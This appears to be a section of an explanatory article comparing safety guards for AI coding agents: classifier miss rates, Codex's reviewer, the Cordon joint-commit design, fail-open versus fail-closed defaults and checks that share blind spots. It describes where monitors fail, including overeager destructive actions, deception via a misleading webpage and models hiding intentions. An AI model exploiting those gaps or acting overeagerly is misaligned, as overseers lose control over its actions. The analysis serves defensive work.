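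### Is a person a better reviewer?

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. People approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when Anthropic introduced auto mode and 97% by August 2026, but that alone doesn't mean they were careless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

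The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. But the gap is so large that the classifier is probably better than a typical user who has already answered dozens of prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production infrastructure themselves.

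People seem to pay more attention when there is less to review. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous, but users had evidently thought about them.

### Which actions reach Codex's reviewer?

In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, any action that the sandbox and permission rules already allow runs without review, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A separate agent reviews requests to go beyond those limits. These include commands that need extra permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites and calls to outside tools that require approval. Only the user can grant permission to operate other apps on the computer.

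*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials, and it stopped and asked the user after the other three.

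The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real cases, but the two figures aren't comparable because the companies used different tests. The 90.3% figure also leaves out harm inside the sandbox. If Codex may edit the project folder, it can delete the source code there without the reviewer receiving a request.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee and isn't meant to protect against a model that hides its intentions. AI control is the study of how people can use AI models safely even if the models might deliberately work against them.

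### Cordon's joint commit

Neither reviewer holds back an agent's approved actions until the whole task is finished, so an early action may have committed before a later one reveals a problem. Cordon, the June 2026 system by Chen and colleagues, delays the commit so that it can check the steps together.

In their main example, an agent investigates a service failure. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and drafts a Slack message to the team. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may carry the key into the message.

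Cordon records which results the agent used for each later step. It applies file changes to a temporary version of the workspace, called shadow state, so the agent can continue with its edited files while the real ones stay the same. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the whole set of changes, messages and permissions against its rules. With $W$ and $D$ for the files written and deleted and $E$ for the outside effects, the condition is

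$$\mathrm{commit} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{valid} \,\land\, \mathrm{staged}(E) \,\land\, \mathrm{recoverable}(W, D)$$

Cordon commits a task only if it complies with the rules, its outside effects have not been released and its file changes are still reversible. It then updates the real files and releases the messages. If the task fails the check, Cordon discards the file changes and the messages. The check combines the observed effects on files with rules about the task's history, including where the content of a message came from.

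Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows for their evaluation. Without a guard, the harmful action took effect in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences, such as permission rules, sandboxes and output filters, stopped it in 14 and detected it too late in five. Cordon stopped it in all 45. In one case, a cleanup command stayed within its permitted folder but deleted far more files than Cordon's rules allowed.

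The perfect score needs some caution because the researchers designed the workflows around the gaps that Cordon is meant to close, and they tested each type of defence separately instead of complete products that combine several. All 45 workflows were harmful, so the test couldn't measure false blocks. On ordinary tasks from two other benchmarks, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% either way on the other. Cordon therefore seems to interfere little with ordinary tasks, although the paper doesn't report how often it wrongly blocked an action.

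An outbox works less well when the agent needs an action's result before it can continue. A Slack message can wait, but an agent that books a flight may need the confirmation number for its next step, and the airline can't provide one until it receives the request. Cordon also can't check a tool's undisclosed effects.

### Order, delay and cost

The order of the checks determines which actions get an expensive review and what evidence the reviewer has.

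| System | Order | Extra work | If a check gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform with a policy engine | Plan, rules, changes | One plan and one rule check per run | Without a valid plan, there is no rule check and nothing to apply |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Permission rules, automatic approval of low-risk actions, classifier | A model's verdict, mainly on shell commands and network access | Blocks the action or, in some cases, asks the user |
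| Codex with automatic review | Sandbox, then reviewer | A review of 7.2% of actions in OpenAI's example | Tells the agent that the review timed out |
| Cordon | Isolated execution, rules for the whole task, release | 23% longer per task if a person approves every request | Discards the changes, repeats the check or asks a person, depending on the stage |

Claude Code's classifier works in two stages to save time. A fast first stage outputs only "yes" or "no" and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, a slower stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked about 850. The second stage reduced this to about 40.

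The second stage can't catch harmful actions that the first let through, and it clears some that the first flagged. On the 52 overeager actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after the second. The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and about 11% of its correct flags. If either stage could block an action by itself, the guard would miss fewer harmful actions but would wrongly block at least as many harmless ones as the first stage alone.

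With Cordon, tasks took an average of 31.4 seconds when a person approved every request, compared with 25.6 seconds without a guard. When the person rejected risky requests, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many runs ended early. Cordon also reduced token use by about a quarter, which Chen and colleagues attribute to stopping unsafe runs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reduction was largest when the person approved every request.

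### When a check is unavailable

A guard needs a default for when a check crashes or takes too long. According to Anthropic, if the server that reviews actions for Claude Code returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, and after ten such responses in a row it usually stops the agent's turn. If the conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier, the user gets an ordinary permission prompt. In an unattended run, nobody can answer a prompt, so the action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work. The gates that Reddy and colleagues built instead let a call proceed if the gate crashes.

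Suppose a check is unavailable for a share $u$ of actions and otherwise has a miss rate $m$ and a false-block rate $f$. The two defaults lead to

$$\text{allow by default: missed harm} = (1-u)\,m + u$$

$$\text{block by default: false blocks} = (1-u)\,f + u$$

With Anthropic's published rates ($m = 0.17$, $f = 0.004$) and a check that is unavailable 1% of the time, allowing by default raises missed harm only from 17% to 17.8%, while blocking by default more than triples false blocks, from 0.4% to 1.4%. Blocking can still be the better default, because a false block often requires only a second attempt, while a deleted database may be impossible to recover. The check may also be unavailable more often when the risk is higher, for example in long sessions, which the formulas don't account for.

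Repeated denials need a limit too, or the agent may keep trying. In an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

It is tempting to multiply the miss rates of two checks. If each misses 10% of harmful actions, it may seem that only 1% will get past both. But the correct formula is

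$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = \Pr(\text{first misses}) \times \Pr(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

The second factor is 10% only if the checks fail independently. If both read only the text `make clean` and the harm is in the Makefile, the second check will probably miss what the first missed, and the combined rate stays close to 10%. Using a different model or a stricter rule doesn't give either check the contents of the Makefile. Similarly, a policy engine that reads only Terraform's plan will repeat any error in the plan.

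Anthropic's experiment with the testers provides a rare measurement of this overlap. The published totals are enough to reconstruct all four combinations:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers rejected 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. A person who reviewed only the commands auto mode allowed would have caught about one in twenty of the dangerous ones. Some dangerous commands probably resembled routine ones, so both the testers and the classifier missed them.

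A second check is more useful if it uses different evidence from the first. This may explain why harm fell so sharply in one of CAPER's tests when the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with an approver that could read the observed effects.

Giving a reviewer more evidence can also create a new overlap between its sources and the agent's. Codex's reviewer receives the results of earlier tool calls, so it can trace a job number to its source. But if a misleading webpage has deceived the agent, the reviewer may read the same page. Claude Code's classifier avoids this because it doesn't receive the page, but it then can't trace the job number. A program could look up the job's owner in the company's records without relying on the webpage or the agent's account of it.
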